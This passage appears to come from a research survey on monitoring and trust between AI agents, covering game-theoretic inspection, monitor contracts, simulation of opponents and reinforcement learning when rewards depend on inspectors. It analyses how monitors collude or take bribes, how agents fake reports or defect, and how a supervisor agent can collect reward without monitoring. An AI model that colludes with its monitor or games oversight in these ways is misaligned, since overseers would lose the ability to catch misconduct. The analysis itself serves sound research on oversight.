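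Hurwicz separates the legal strategies, which the rules of a game allow, from the illegal ones that players could also use. The "true game" includes both. He rejects the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself since no player gains by deviating alone. His objection is that the definition compares only legal moves. The table above has rows for A inspecting and not inspecting, but none for A inventing a finding or keeping quiet in return for a share of B's gain.

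Hurwicz thought the regress often ends in practice, and gave several examples. Some rules need no guard, such as a car park's exit rule enforced by spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have both the power to discipline others and ethical standards that rule out corruption. Voters can remove corrupt supervisors, even though the lowest guardians police the voters. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting operation that helped their own careers.

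The lecture also describes a circle in which three guards are enough for everyone to have a watcher. Guard 1 protects a treasure and checks guard 3, who checks guard 2, who checks guard 1. But Hurwicz says only that the circle succeeds if watching someone makes that person truthful, and whether it does was the original question. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, adds that the arrangement looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has indirect control over its own monitor. Guard 1 can be lenient with guard 3, who can be lenient with guard 2, who can be lenient with guard 1.

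### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the work and report truthfully, even when nobody else can see what the monitor saw. The 2010 working version introduces the problem with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check the till against the night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, or for a clean till, Bob will report whichever result earns the bonus without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

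In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which kind of night it is without counting.

The formal version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working and monitoring each take one unit of effort. Robinson learns exactly what Friday did if he monitors, and nothing if he rests. Suppose the owner wants Friday to work 90% of the time and Robinson to monitor 20% of the time.

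1. The owner privately tells Friday to work, with probability 0.9, or to shirk, with probability 0.1. Robinson does not learn which.
2. Independently, the owner privately asks Robinson to monitor, with probability 0.2. Friday does not learn whether this has happened.
3. If the owner asked for monitoring, Robinson reports whether Friday worked.
4. The owner compares the report with the instruction. If both are "work", Robinson receives 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and Friday receives 1/0.2, or 5. If both are "shirk", Robinson receives 1/0.1, or 10, and Friday receives nothing. If they differ, neither receives anything.

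If Robinson monitors, his report always matches, and he earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average. If he rests, he saves a unit of effort but has to guess. Always reporting "work" gives him 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2, and always reporting "shirk" gives him 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. So he loses nothing by monitoring honestly, and slightly larger payments would make it strictly better. Friday's incentives also balance. When he is told to work, obeying earns him 5 on the 20% of occasions when Robinson monitors. This averages 1, which equals the effort he would save by shirking.

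The planted violations are essential because if Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right answer in advance and stop monitoring, and then Friday would stop working. The owner can therefore get as close to full compliance as she likes, but cannot reach it. She also loses some of Friday's work to the planted violations, although Rahman notes that a harmless signal, such as having Friday change the colour of his socks, would work as well.

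Many organisations already work this way. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol to see whether the full sum reached the property clerk. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, mixes images of known quality into the ones it pays people to judge. In the purchasing case, the firm could slip a made-up supplier into B's report and make A's reward depend on finding it.

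This still leaves ways of cheating that no test could expose. Rahman argues that an undetectable deviation by the monitor is not much of a threat. If it leaves everything that others can observe unchanged, whatever the worker does, then it must still reveal when the worker shirks. For example, if Bob weighs the coins instead of counting them and no one can tell the difference, the owner can let him weigh them. Weighing might have an undetectable shortcut of its own, and so on, but a monitor with a finite number of options eventually runs out of shortcuts worth taking, so the owner does not need an endless series of monitors.

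### What the contract assumes

The owner must be able to keep the instructions secret, prove afterwards what they were, and commit to the payments. Rahman relaxes the need for proof by having the owner ask Friday whether he worked. Both agents must also be risk neutral (they care only about average pay). The payments may have to be very large. If the owner plants a violation 1% of the time, she has to pay 100 for a correct report of "shirk". If that payment were capped at 20, she would have to plant violations at least 5% of the time.

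The owner also has to be a third party. If Robinson owned the business, he would never confirm that Friday had worked, because he would then have to pay him. If Friday owned it, he could disobey his own secret instruction to avoid paying Robinson. So two agents that inspect each other, with nobody above them, can't use this contract as it stands. The contract gives Robinson a reason to be honest but assumes that the owner is honest.

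Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, motivates the monitor without any planted violations. A system designer hires a supervisor agent to oversee a team of worker agents, who do not monitor one another. The designer can't see how much the supervisor monitors, and pays it a fixed sum plus a share β of the team's measured output. Monitoring does not raise that output on average. It only makes the measurement less noisy, and so makes the supervisor's own pay less variable. The supervisor's best level of monitoring is

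m = βσ√(rG/2k),

where σ and G describe the noise, k is the cost of monitoring and r is how strongly the supervisor dislikes risk.

If r is zero, so is m. A supervisor that maximizes only average reward, as a standard reinforcement learner does, would collect its reward without monitoring anything. Ray argues that machines may have reasons to avoid risk, since a very low payoff could use up an agent's budget and make it shut down. That may be true of some systems, but a designer would have to build in the risk aversion. The supervisor in the model also has no report to falsify, so the model omits that half of Ann's problem.

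### When the monitor can be bought

Rahman's contract fails if Friday reveals his instructions to Robinson. Robinson can then rest and still give the matching answer, which raises his average payoff from 2 to 3. Friday can shirk on days when he is told to work and still collect, which raises his average payoff from 1 to 2. Rahman points out that keeping quiet remains an equilibrium, since nothing Friday says is binding. That is somewhat reassuring if the two can't communicate easily, but they both gain by talking. Strulovici notes that the contract is also vulnerable to corruption between the owner and the worker.

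In Strulovici's model, each monitor in a chain investigates the one before. The first monitor may accuse a suspect, the second may accuse the first of making up the accusation, and so on. Each accuser earns a reward, and each accused pays a fine. Investigations cost money and sometimes fail to uncover the truth. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can offer to hide it if the wrongdoer pays.

To prevent that bribe, the reward for exposing a wrongdoer has to be at least as large as the fine the wrongdoer faces. But such a large reward also tempts the monitor to invent accusations. Only the fine for a false accusation deters this, and since the next monitor does not always catch one, the fine has to be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward then has to be at least as large as that fine, so rewards must keep growing along the chain. Suppose an investigation costs 1, exposes a guilty party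 half the time, and no reward can exceed 10. Strulovici's inequality then requires each reward to be at least 5% larger than the last, and rewards starting at 1 would pass the limit after 45 levels.

If rewards have any upper limit, some monitor stops investigating honestly once they reach it. The monitor before that one then has nothing to fear from an investigation, so it stops too, and so on back to the first, until nobody in the chain investigates truthfully. Strulovici's answer to Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?", is therefore "no one" if monitors can strike such bargains and have no scruples.

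Real chains are short, and many wrongdoers would not dare to offer a bribe, so the theorem describes a worst case. Strulovici takes it to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour, which Hurwicz's intervenors would supply. Hurwicz thought that self-interest could sometimes suffice without them, as when voters remove corrupt officials, but the theorem rules this out for a chain in which every monitor can bargain with the next. Among programs, the honest party could be an inspector whose code others have proved will not accept a bribe to stay silent.

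### Paying to simulate the other agent

A buyer who can walk away has a reason to check regardless of anyone's contract. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* by letting one player pay to run a perfect simulation of the other.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines and both get nothing. If she can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do, then in the new equilibrium she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

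These are the probabilities of the inspection game. Compared with cooperating, stealing gains Bobble $125,000 if Alice does not look and loses it $25,000 if she does, so she looks with probability 125/150. Looking costs Alice $7,000 and avoids a $100,000 loss if Bobble steals, so Bobble steals with probability 7/100. If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would use it just as often, and Bobble would steal 1% of the time.

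Kovařík and colleagues prove that, with a minor condition on ties, simulation introduces an equilibrium that is better for both players in any "generalised trust game" if it takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance, so lack of trust in that player is the only obstacle. The players may still not reach the better equilibrium. In the Bobble example, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without simulating Bobble.

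Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another example, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but a wrong guess leads to prison, so without simulation the first partner doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the first partner could use it to learn the password and take the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

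In other games only one side loses. When the players' interests are directly opposed, simulation can't hurt the simulator or help the player it simulates. In other cases, though, the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. In one small game, the row player, who can simulate, gets 2 and the column player gets 1 in the only equilibrium without simulation. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the column player switches actions, knowing that the row player will see this and adapt. The row player then gets 1 and the column player gets 2. Kovařík and colleagues show that deciding whether simulation benefits both players is computationally hard, so there is no quick general test for which effect it will have.

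All this assumes that the simulation reveals the other player's exact action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers simulation that reveals only the probability of each action. This is closer to what reading a neural network's parameters could provide, because many learned policies choose actions partly at random.

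The benefit disappears in the basic trust game. In the paper's version, cooperation earns each side 20, while defection costs Alice 100 and gains Bob 100. Once Alice has paid to simulate Bob's robot, she can't recover that cost, so she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, the rate at which trusting it breaks even. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often. But if Alice only breaks even by trusting the robot, she doesn't recoup the cost of simulating it. She therefore never simulates it, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out. The same failure occurs in every game in which the robot sees Alice's move before acting.

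Alice can avoid this if she has an option between full trust and none. Suppose she can secretly trust the robot with less, so that each side earns 10 if it cooperates and she loses only 25 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually sends a robot that cooperates that often, and both sides profit if the cost of looking is low. Learning only the probabilities can also be an advantage where privacy matters, because a partner who learned that the password was random would still not know what it was.

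### Checking over time

An inspector who returns repeatedly must also decide when to inspect. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer visits than there are time periods, and the inspectee, who can count the visits, violates in at most one period. After each period, the players face a smaller version of the same game.

Take two months and one visit. A successful violation gains the inspectee 1 and costs the inspector 1, and a caught violation does the reverse. If the inspector visits in the first month and finds nothing, no visits remain, and the inspectee violates safely in the second, for a payoff of −1 to the inspector. If the inspector waits and the inspectee complies, the visit is still available for the second month, and the inspectee complies again, for 0. Let p be the probability of a visit in the first month and v(2,1) the inspector's expected payoff with two months and one visit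 left. The inspector chooses p so that the result is the same whether the inspectee complies or violates at first:

v(2,1) = p(−1) + (1 − p)(0) = p(1) + (1 − p)(−1).

This gives p = 1/3 and v(2,1) = −1/3. The value for two months then goes into the equation for three:

v(3,1) = p(−1) + (1 − p)(−1/3) = p(1) + (1 − p)(−1),

so p = 1/4 and v(3,1) = −1/2. Longer games follow in the same way.

von Stengel extended the game to several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material by someone who needs a certain amount for a bomb. An inspector normally doesn't know how many earlier violations went unnoticed, which might seem to make planning impossible. But the best inspection probability turns out not to depend on it. With three months and one visit, it is 1/4 whether the inspectee intends one violation or two, although the chance of a violation in the first month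 rises from 1/4 to 5/12. This works only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the inspectee stood to gain from it. If the inspector can commit to these probabilities in advance, and a caught violation is bad for both sides, the inspectee complies for as long as any visits remain and violates once they have run out.

Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, let the inspector check at any time, at a cost, instead of fixing the number of visits. The inspector is a principal, such as a donor country, that continually decides whether to keep funding an agent. The agent's quality is either good or bad and changes only occasionally, and good quality is more likely to last if the agent makes an effort. The principal learns the current quality only by inspecting and can't commit to future inspections. Trust is the probability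 the principal assigns to the agent's quality being good.

After an inspection finds good quality, trust is high and the principal funds the agent without inspecting. The agent stops making an effort, and trust declines. If quality is subject to a random shock once every two years on average, trust falls from 1 to about 0.61 after a year without effort. Once trust is low enough, the principal begins inspecting at random and the agent begins to make some effort. As in the inspection game, more effort would give the principal less reason to inspect, and less inspection would give the agent less reason to work, so effort and inspection both settle at intermediate levels.

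After a bad result, the principal stops both funding and inspecting. The agent may then work hard until trust has recovered enough for the principal to inspect again, or it may give up, in which case the principal never inspects again. At this stage, the principal benefits from inspecting only if the agent has probably improved, and the agent benefits from improving only if an inspection is coming. Achim and Knoepfle show that messages from the agent can help the two sides coordinate here, but not when trust is high, because their interests are then too opposed. They see similar cycles in aid to Pakistan and Kenya, where rising corruption led donors to freeze funds and reforms later led them to resume funding.

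Lowering the cost of inspection reduces faking in the one-off game, but it can backfire here. The principal is tempted to inspect more often, which makes the relationship less valuable to the agent. If that value falls far enough, the agent no longer finds any effort worthwhile, and equilibria in which the agent works disappear.

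## Theory of learning when rewards depend on what inspectors find

The players in the economic models know the payoffs and can work out how often to cheat or inspect. A reinforcement learner has only the rewards it collects to learn from, and the usual learning methods rely on an assumption that doesn't hold when rewards depend on inspection.

### A world that does not read the policy

Most reinforcement learning theory describes the world as a Markov decision process. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that what happens next in such a process depends only on the current state and the agent's latest action. The agent's policy therefore matters only through the actions it produces. For example, an agent that fakes today's report can expect the same reward for that report whether it fakes every report or one in a thousand.

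Under this assumption, trial and error works like a controlled experiment. The learner fakes on some days, vets on others, and compares the average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows how such an experiment can mislead. Suppose a self-driving car chooses a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which it chose, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving earns a higher average reward because it causes fewer accidents. But once cars of this type drive carefully everywhere, people learn that they can cut them off. Trips take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment missed these effects because it measured what happens when a car drives carefully for a day rather than as a policy.

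Bell and colleagues call this kind of environment a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and next states depend on the policy itself as well as on the state and action. This dependence on the policy arises when agents inspect one another. The model does not assume that whoever reads the policy responds rationally, so it also covers drivers who take advantage of an overly cautious car out of habit.

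### A predictor that reads the policy

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but agents that do so usually find the opaque box empty.

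*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | 11 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The predictor reads p with accuracy α, which runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, and expects one-boxing with probability

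p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If α is 1, this equals p. If α is 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever the agent's policy. The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor expected one-boxing, plus 1 whenever it two-boxes, so its expected reward is

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing changes an agent's average reward by 10(2α − 1) − 1, or 20α − 11, so one-boxing earns more exactly when α exceeds 0.55. When α = 0.9, always one-boxing averages 9 and always two-boxing averages 2.

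The same calculation applies to the purchasing deal if agent A reads B's policy with accuracy α and vets when it expects B to vet. B's firm gains 2 when A vets and loses 1 when B does, so vetting is the better policy for B when 2(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.75. The inspector has to be more accurate than in Newcomb's problem because vetting gives up half of what it can gain, while one-boxing gives up only a tenth.

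Aryal and colleagues built an agent that computed the expected reward of each policy on a list of candidates, and it chose the best one at every predictor accuracy they tried. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, and any agent that compared whole policies by expected reward could have done as well.

### Where value-based learners end up

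Bell and colleagues studied learners that start without this knowledge. A value-based learner, such as one using Q-learning, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated long-run reward, or Q-value, and occasionally tries the others.

Suppose such a learner faces the $10 version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and at first takes one box half the time. The opaque box is full half the time, so one-boxing averages $5 and two-boxing averages $6, and the learner shifts towards two-boxing. When it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to $1 and $2, but two-boxing still earns $1 more. The learner continues until it almost always takes both boxes and earns about $1, when it could have earned $10. Its estimates of each action's value are accurate throughout, but only under its current policy, so it never compares policies.

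Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available when the world responds to that policy. A value-based learner can converge only to ratifiable policies if its estimates become accurate and it ends up almost always taking the action it rates highest. Q-learning meets these conditions if it tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in the policy produce only small changes in the world's response. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem.

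A value-based learner would therefore not learn to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot described earlier. Always vetting would bring it more reward when ε is small, but always faking is the only ratifiable policy, because faking brings more reward within any given deal. The learner would also not learn to cooperate when playing against its own policy. Bell and colleagues note that a policy in a symmetric game of that kind is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

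Ratifiable policies are not always bad. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to mix the three moves evenly. Other games have several ratifiable policies of different quality. If two players get 2 each for both choosing *a*, 1 each for both choosing *b*, and nothing otherwise, a learner that plays against its own policy can settle on *b*.

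A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. It only has to be indifferent among the actions it still takes, so any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing. This is weak support for trust, because the learner keeps one-boxing only as long as it doesn't find out the reward for two-boxing.

The more promising remedy is to assign values to policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that do this usually settle on the best of the policies they consider, and more recent neural networks that estimate a policy's value from the policy itself. They consider it an open question whether those networks are practical.

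### Learners that never settle

Some value-based learners never converge to any policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find them. Death is more likely to be in whichever city the traveller favours, so the only ratifiable policy, and also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner takes its top-rated action except for a small and shrinking share of the time, so it cannot mix evenly and therefore cannot converge.

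A softmax learner chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, and a "temperature" sets how strongly it favours the best one. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which Death's visit to Aleppo is less bad, so that the best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it, and they proved that the learner almost surely never converges.

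A simpler game seems to have the same effect. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own probabilities, and the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled among the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that even the overall share of each move never settles. If an inspector measured such a learner's habits over any period, the results would be a poor guide to its habits in the next period.

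### Beliefs about agents that have beliefs

A learner could instead try to predict the other agents. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of policies that another agent might have, gives each a probability, updates the probabilities as it observes that agent's behaviour, and chooses whatever is best given its current beliefs. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian learners who play a known game repeatedly end up close to a Nash equilibrium, provided each gave positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

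The condition is hard to meet when every agent is learning. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect for good. The best response to such beliefs is a policy of the same form, so each agent's actual policy is one the other considers possible. The two will either cooperate forever or defect from some round onwards. If the agents also consider tit for tat possible, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider, and the guarantee is lost.

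This is the usual outcome, because finding the best response to every policy on a list normally takes more computing power than any policy on the list has. Two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other, just as two inspectors that inspect each other cannot each have the larger proof budget. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich list could work, and 22 years passed before anyone found one that did.

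The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that every agent can consult. An agent submits a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

The programs in these questions can query the oracle too, even about themselves. A program could query whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the two outputs are equally likely, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. A reflective oracle ends the regress with probabilities that remain correct after every program has consulted them, whereas Löb's theorem ended it between two DupocBots with a proof that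 makes its own conclusion true.

An agent can use the oracle to choose its best action. If actions *a* and *b* have values between 0 and 1, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½[value(*a*) − value(*b*) + 1]

and asks whether this is more than one half. It takes *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no. When the values are equal, the oracle's random answer decides, which lets the agents play equilibria that require randomness. Leike and colleagues proved that the policies computable with a reflective oracle include every ordinary computable policy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Each agent's list can therefore contain all the others.

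### What converges, and to what

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents must also learn what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who play this game without knowing its rules. Each starts out almost certain that leaving its routine would mean zero reward forever. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its routine, but they never try, so they don't find out that their belief is wrong.

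Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It therefore eventually acts on every hypothesis it has not ruled out. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this over the oracle's class, then for any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1.

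The guarantee does not cover situations that never arise. An agent that has never seen a partner cheat may have a policy that responds poorly to cheating, and an inspector who reads the policy would find that response. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and it could be mutual defection. Finally, the other agents in this theory respond only to what they observe during play and do not read the policy's code.

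Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) repaired and extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and the agents are purely Bayesian. They supplied a solution and dropped the 2016 paper's assumption that the agents know the others are Bayesian. They also extended the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs. All the agents must still consult the same oracle, and two rival firms would have no obvious way to arrange this.

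The policies in these results are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell when an approximation is close enough. Leike and colleagues construct the oracle in stages. At stage k, their procedure has a table of answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs for k steps to check the table for contradictions, and backtracks if it cannot extend the table consistently. Ten questions already allow about 10³⁰ possible tables. The construction shows that the oracle is closer to being computable than a device that decides whether any program halts, but nobody could use the construction for a practical decision such as choosing between two suppliers.

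### Planning for the worst case

An agent without an oracle will usually have a list of hypotheses that omits the true one, and it can then become confident in false beliefs. Infra-Bayesianism, which Aryal and colleagues use for their agent, tries to limit the harm this causes. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Elsewhere it considers a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case in that set.

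Aryal and colleagues tested the infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and a standard Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret (the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the truth) was 610, while the infra-Bayesian agent's was 9.6. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, it lost 0.4, while the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40 because it avoided a risk that was rarely present.

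No predictor reads the agent's policy in this experiment, so the paper tests learning and policy dependence separately but not together. The implementation also handles only small, single-state problems. The worst-case rule is probably most useful when the other party can manipulate the evidence, for example by behaving well until the stakes are high.

### Agents that predict themselves

In all the models so far, an agent has beliefs about the rest of the world but not about its own policy. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe, so evidence about themselves can also be evidence about others. For example, an agent that runs on the same base model as its partner can reason that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations.

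This changes what the agent does in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agent believes its partner will make the same choice with probability s. With the purchasing payoffs, it expects 2s if it vets and s + 3(1 − s) if it fakes, so vetting is better when s is above 0.75. The threshold for a predictor's accuracy is the same, although here neither agent has read the other's code.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, so it recommends faking, since vetting doesn't cause the partner to vet. When an overseer sets the rewards, the overseer's reasoning also matters. Oesterheld (2019) points out that two decision theories guide an agent that seeks an overseer's approval. The agent uses one to pursue a high score, and the overseer uses the other to work out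 what score an action deserves.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The researchers use reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth. The agents expect some similarity to one another from the start, because they favour simple hypotheses and a world of similar agents takes less information to describe.

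The equilibrium is subjective, which matters for trust because an agent that wrongly believes its partner is its twin may cooperate and be exploited. A deal would give it evidence of the mistake, but the purchasing agents make only one, so the evidence would come too late. Meulemans and colleagues also define an objective version of the equilibrium, based on how similar the agents really are, but their convergence proof is for the subjective one. They criticise the opponent-aware gradient methods used in simulations, which often assume that the other agent is not opponent-aware itself.

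### Environments that run the agent

An inspector with a copy of an agent can put the copy in situations that the original never meets. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built a library of learning problems that work this way in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. The environment's response in these problems can depend on what the agent would do after any history, whereas in Bell and colleagues' model it can depend only on what the agent would do if its latest observation were different.

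In one problem, Tempting Button, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent's reward in these rooms is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent to see whether it would push a button if there were one, and gives a reward of −1 if it would and 1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room, and never pushing averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. Three of them averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, and the best, PPO, averaged −0.24. Each push earns a point, and the learner cannot observe that its losses in empty rooms come from its willingness to push.

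Another problem, Ignore Rewards, gives the agent a reward of 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. For this kind of problem, Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken each action in its history. If so, it acts as usual. If not, it treats the history as not real and repeats its first action from then on.

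The copy in Ignore Rewards receives the original's actions but none of its rewards. Eventually its history contains an action it would not have taken without rewards, and it freezes. From then on, the original earns 1 by repeating its first action, a strategy that an ordinary learner can discover. In an ordinary environment, the modified agent behaves as before because its real history always passes the check. When Alexander and colleagues combined Ignore Rewards with the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the modification clearly improved the scores of PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN.

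The reality check cannot help in Tempting Button, because the environment changes only what the copy currently sees. The copy's past actions are all genuine, so it never freezes. The check cannot help in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. The modified agent would do worse in an environment that punished freezing, and Alexander and colleagues only informally conjecture that it has a general advantage.

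The reality check is at best partly useful to an inspector. The agent scores better because its copy stops revealing anything, not because the agent understands itself better. An inspector who wanted to know how the agent would act after an unusual sequence of events would often see only a frozen copy.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, give the learner information about itself instead. Their example is a video-game guard that should ignore a player who has drunk a certain potion, unless the player is about to steal the treasure. During training, the environment penalizes the guard for doing anything other than what it would do if the player were not there. Alexander and Pedersen compute that hypothetical action and add it to what the guard sees, so that the guard can learn to match it. They argue only informally that this helps. It would not be enough in Tempting Button,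 where a learner that saw its own hypothetical push would still earn a point for every real one.

They also point out that if the agent chooses actions with a random number generator, questioning it can advance the generator and change what it does next. An inspector therefore needs to question a separate copy, or an agent whose state does not change when it is questioned.

### What a learner needs

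These results support five requirements for a learner whose reward depends on inspection.

- **It must compare whole policies.** Bell and colleagues' theorem shows that a learner which values only actions, and keeps exploring, cannot settle on one-boxing.
- **It must be able to settle on a random mixture.** Death in Damascus defeats ε-greedy learners because they cannot.
- **It must consider that others may be learners as capable as itself.** Kalai and Lehrer's result depends on this, and adding tit for tat to a short list of policies is enough to break it.
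- **It must keep testing its beliefs, but with care.** The matching-pennies agents never test theirs and stay wrong forever. Thompson sampling does test them, but its guarantee ignores losses along the way, and a partner who never forgives a fake report makes one test very expensive.
- **Its training must cover situations it never meets.** Alexander and colleagues prove that two agents which act identically in every situation they can actually reach may still earn different rewards when the environment can run them.

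Q-learning, softmax learners, PPO, DQN and the reality check all run on ordinary computers, but none generally meets the first requirement. Comparing whole policies is practical when there are few candidates, as in the $10 version of Newcomb's problem. A learner without a model of its inspectors could try each policy long enough for the inspectors to react, but this soon becomes slow as the number of candidates grows. The methods based on reflective oracles, including Thompson sampling over the oracle's class and the universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues, are computable only in the limit. The most similar practical systems may be large pretrained models that already predict actions and observations in one sequence, although no grain-of-truth theorem covers them.

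## Simulations of learners that can read each other's parameters

A learner that compares whole policies, as the theory requires, can still end up defecting if the agent that inspects it is also learning. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) simulates pairs of agents in this position. (This is Adrian Hutter, not the Hutter who worked on grains of truth.) Two agents play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, adjust their parameters, and play again with their new policies. Their policies ignore earlier games, so neither can punish the other for past behavior. Agents can benefit from cooperating only because each predicts how the other will treat it.

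### An agent described by four probabilities

Each agent's parameters set four probabilities:

- p, the chance that it predicts the other agent before acting
- v, the chance that it cooperates when it acts without predicting
- c, the chance that it cooperates after predicting cooperation
- d, the chance that it cooperates after predicting defection

Hutter caps p at 0.999, so the grounding probability is at least 0.001. The policies available to a learner include ε-grounded FairBot, which has v = 1, c = 1, d = 0 and p = 1 − ε.

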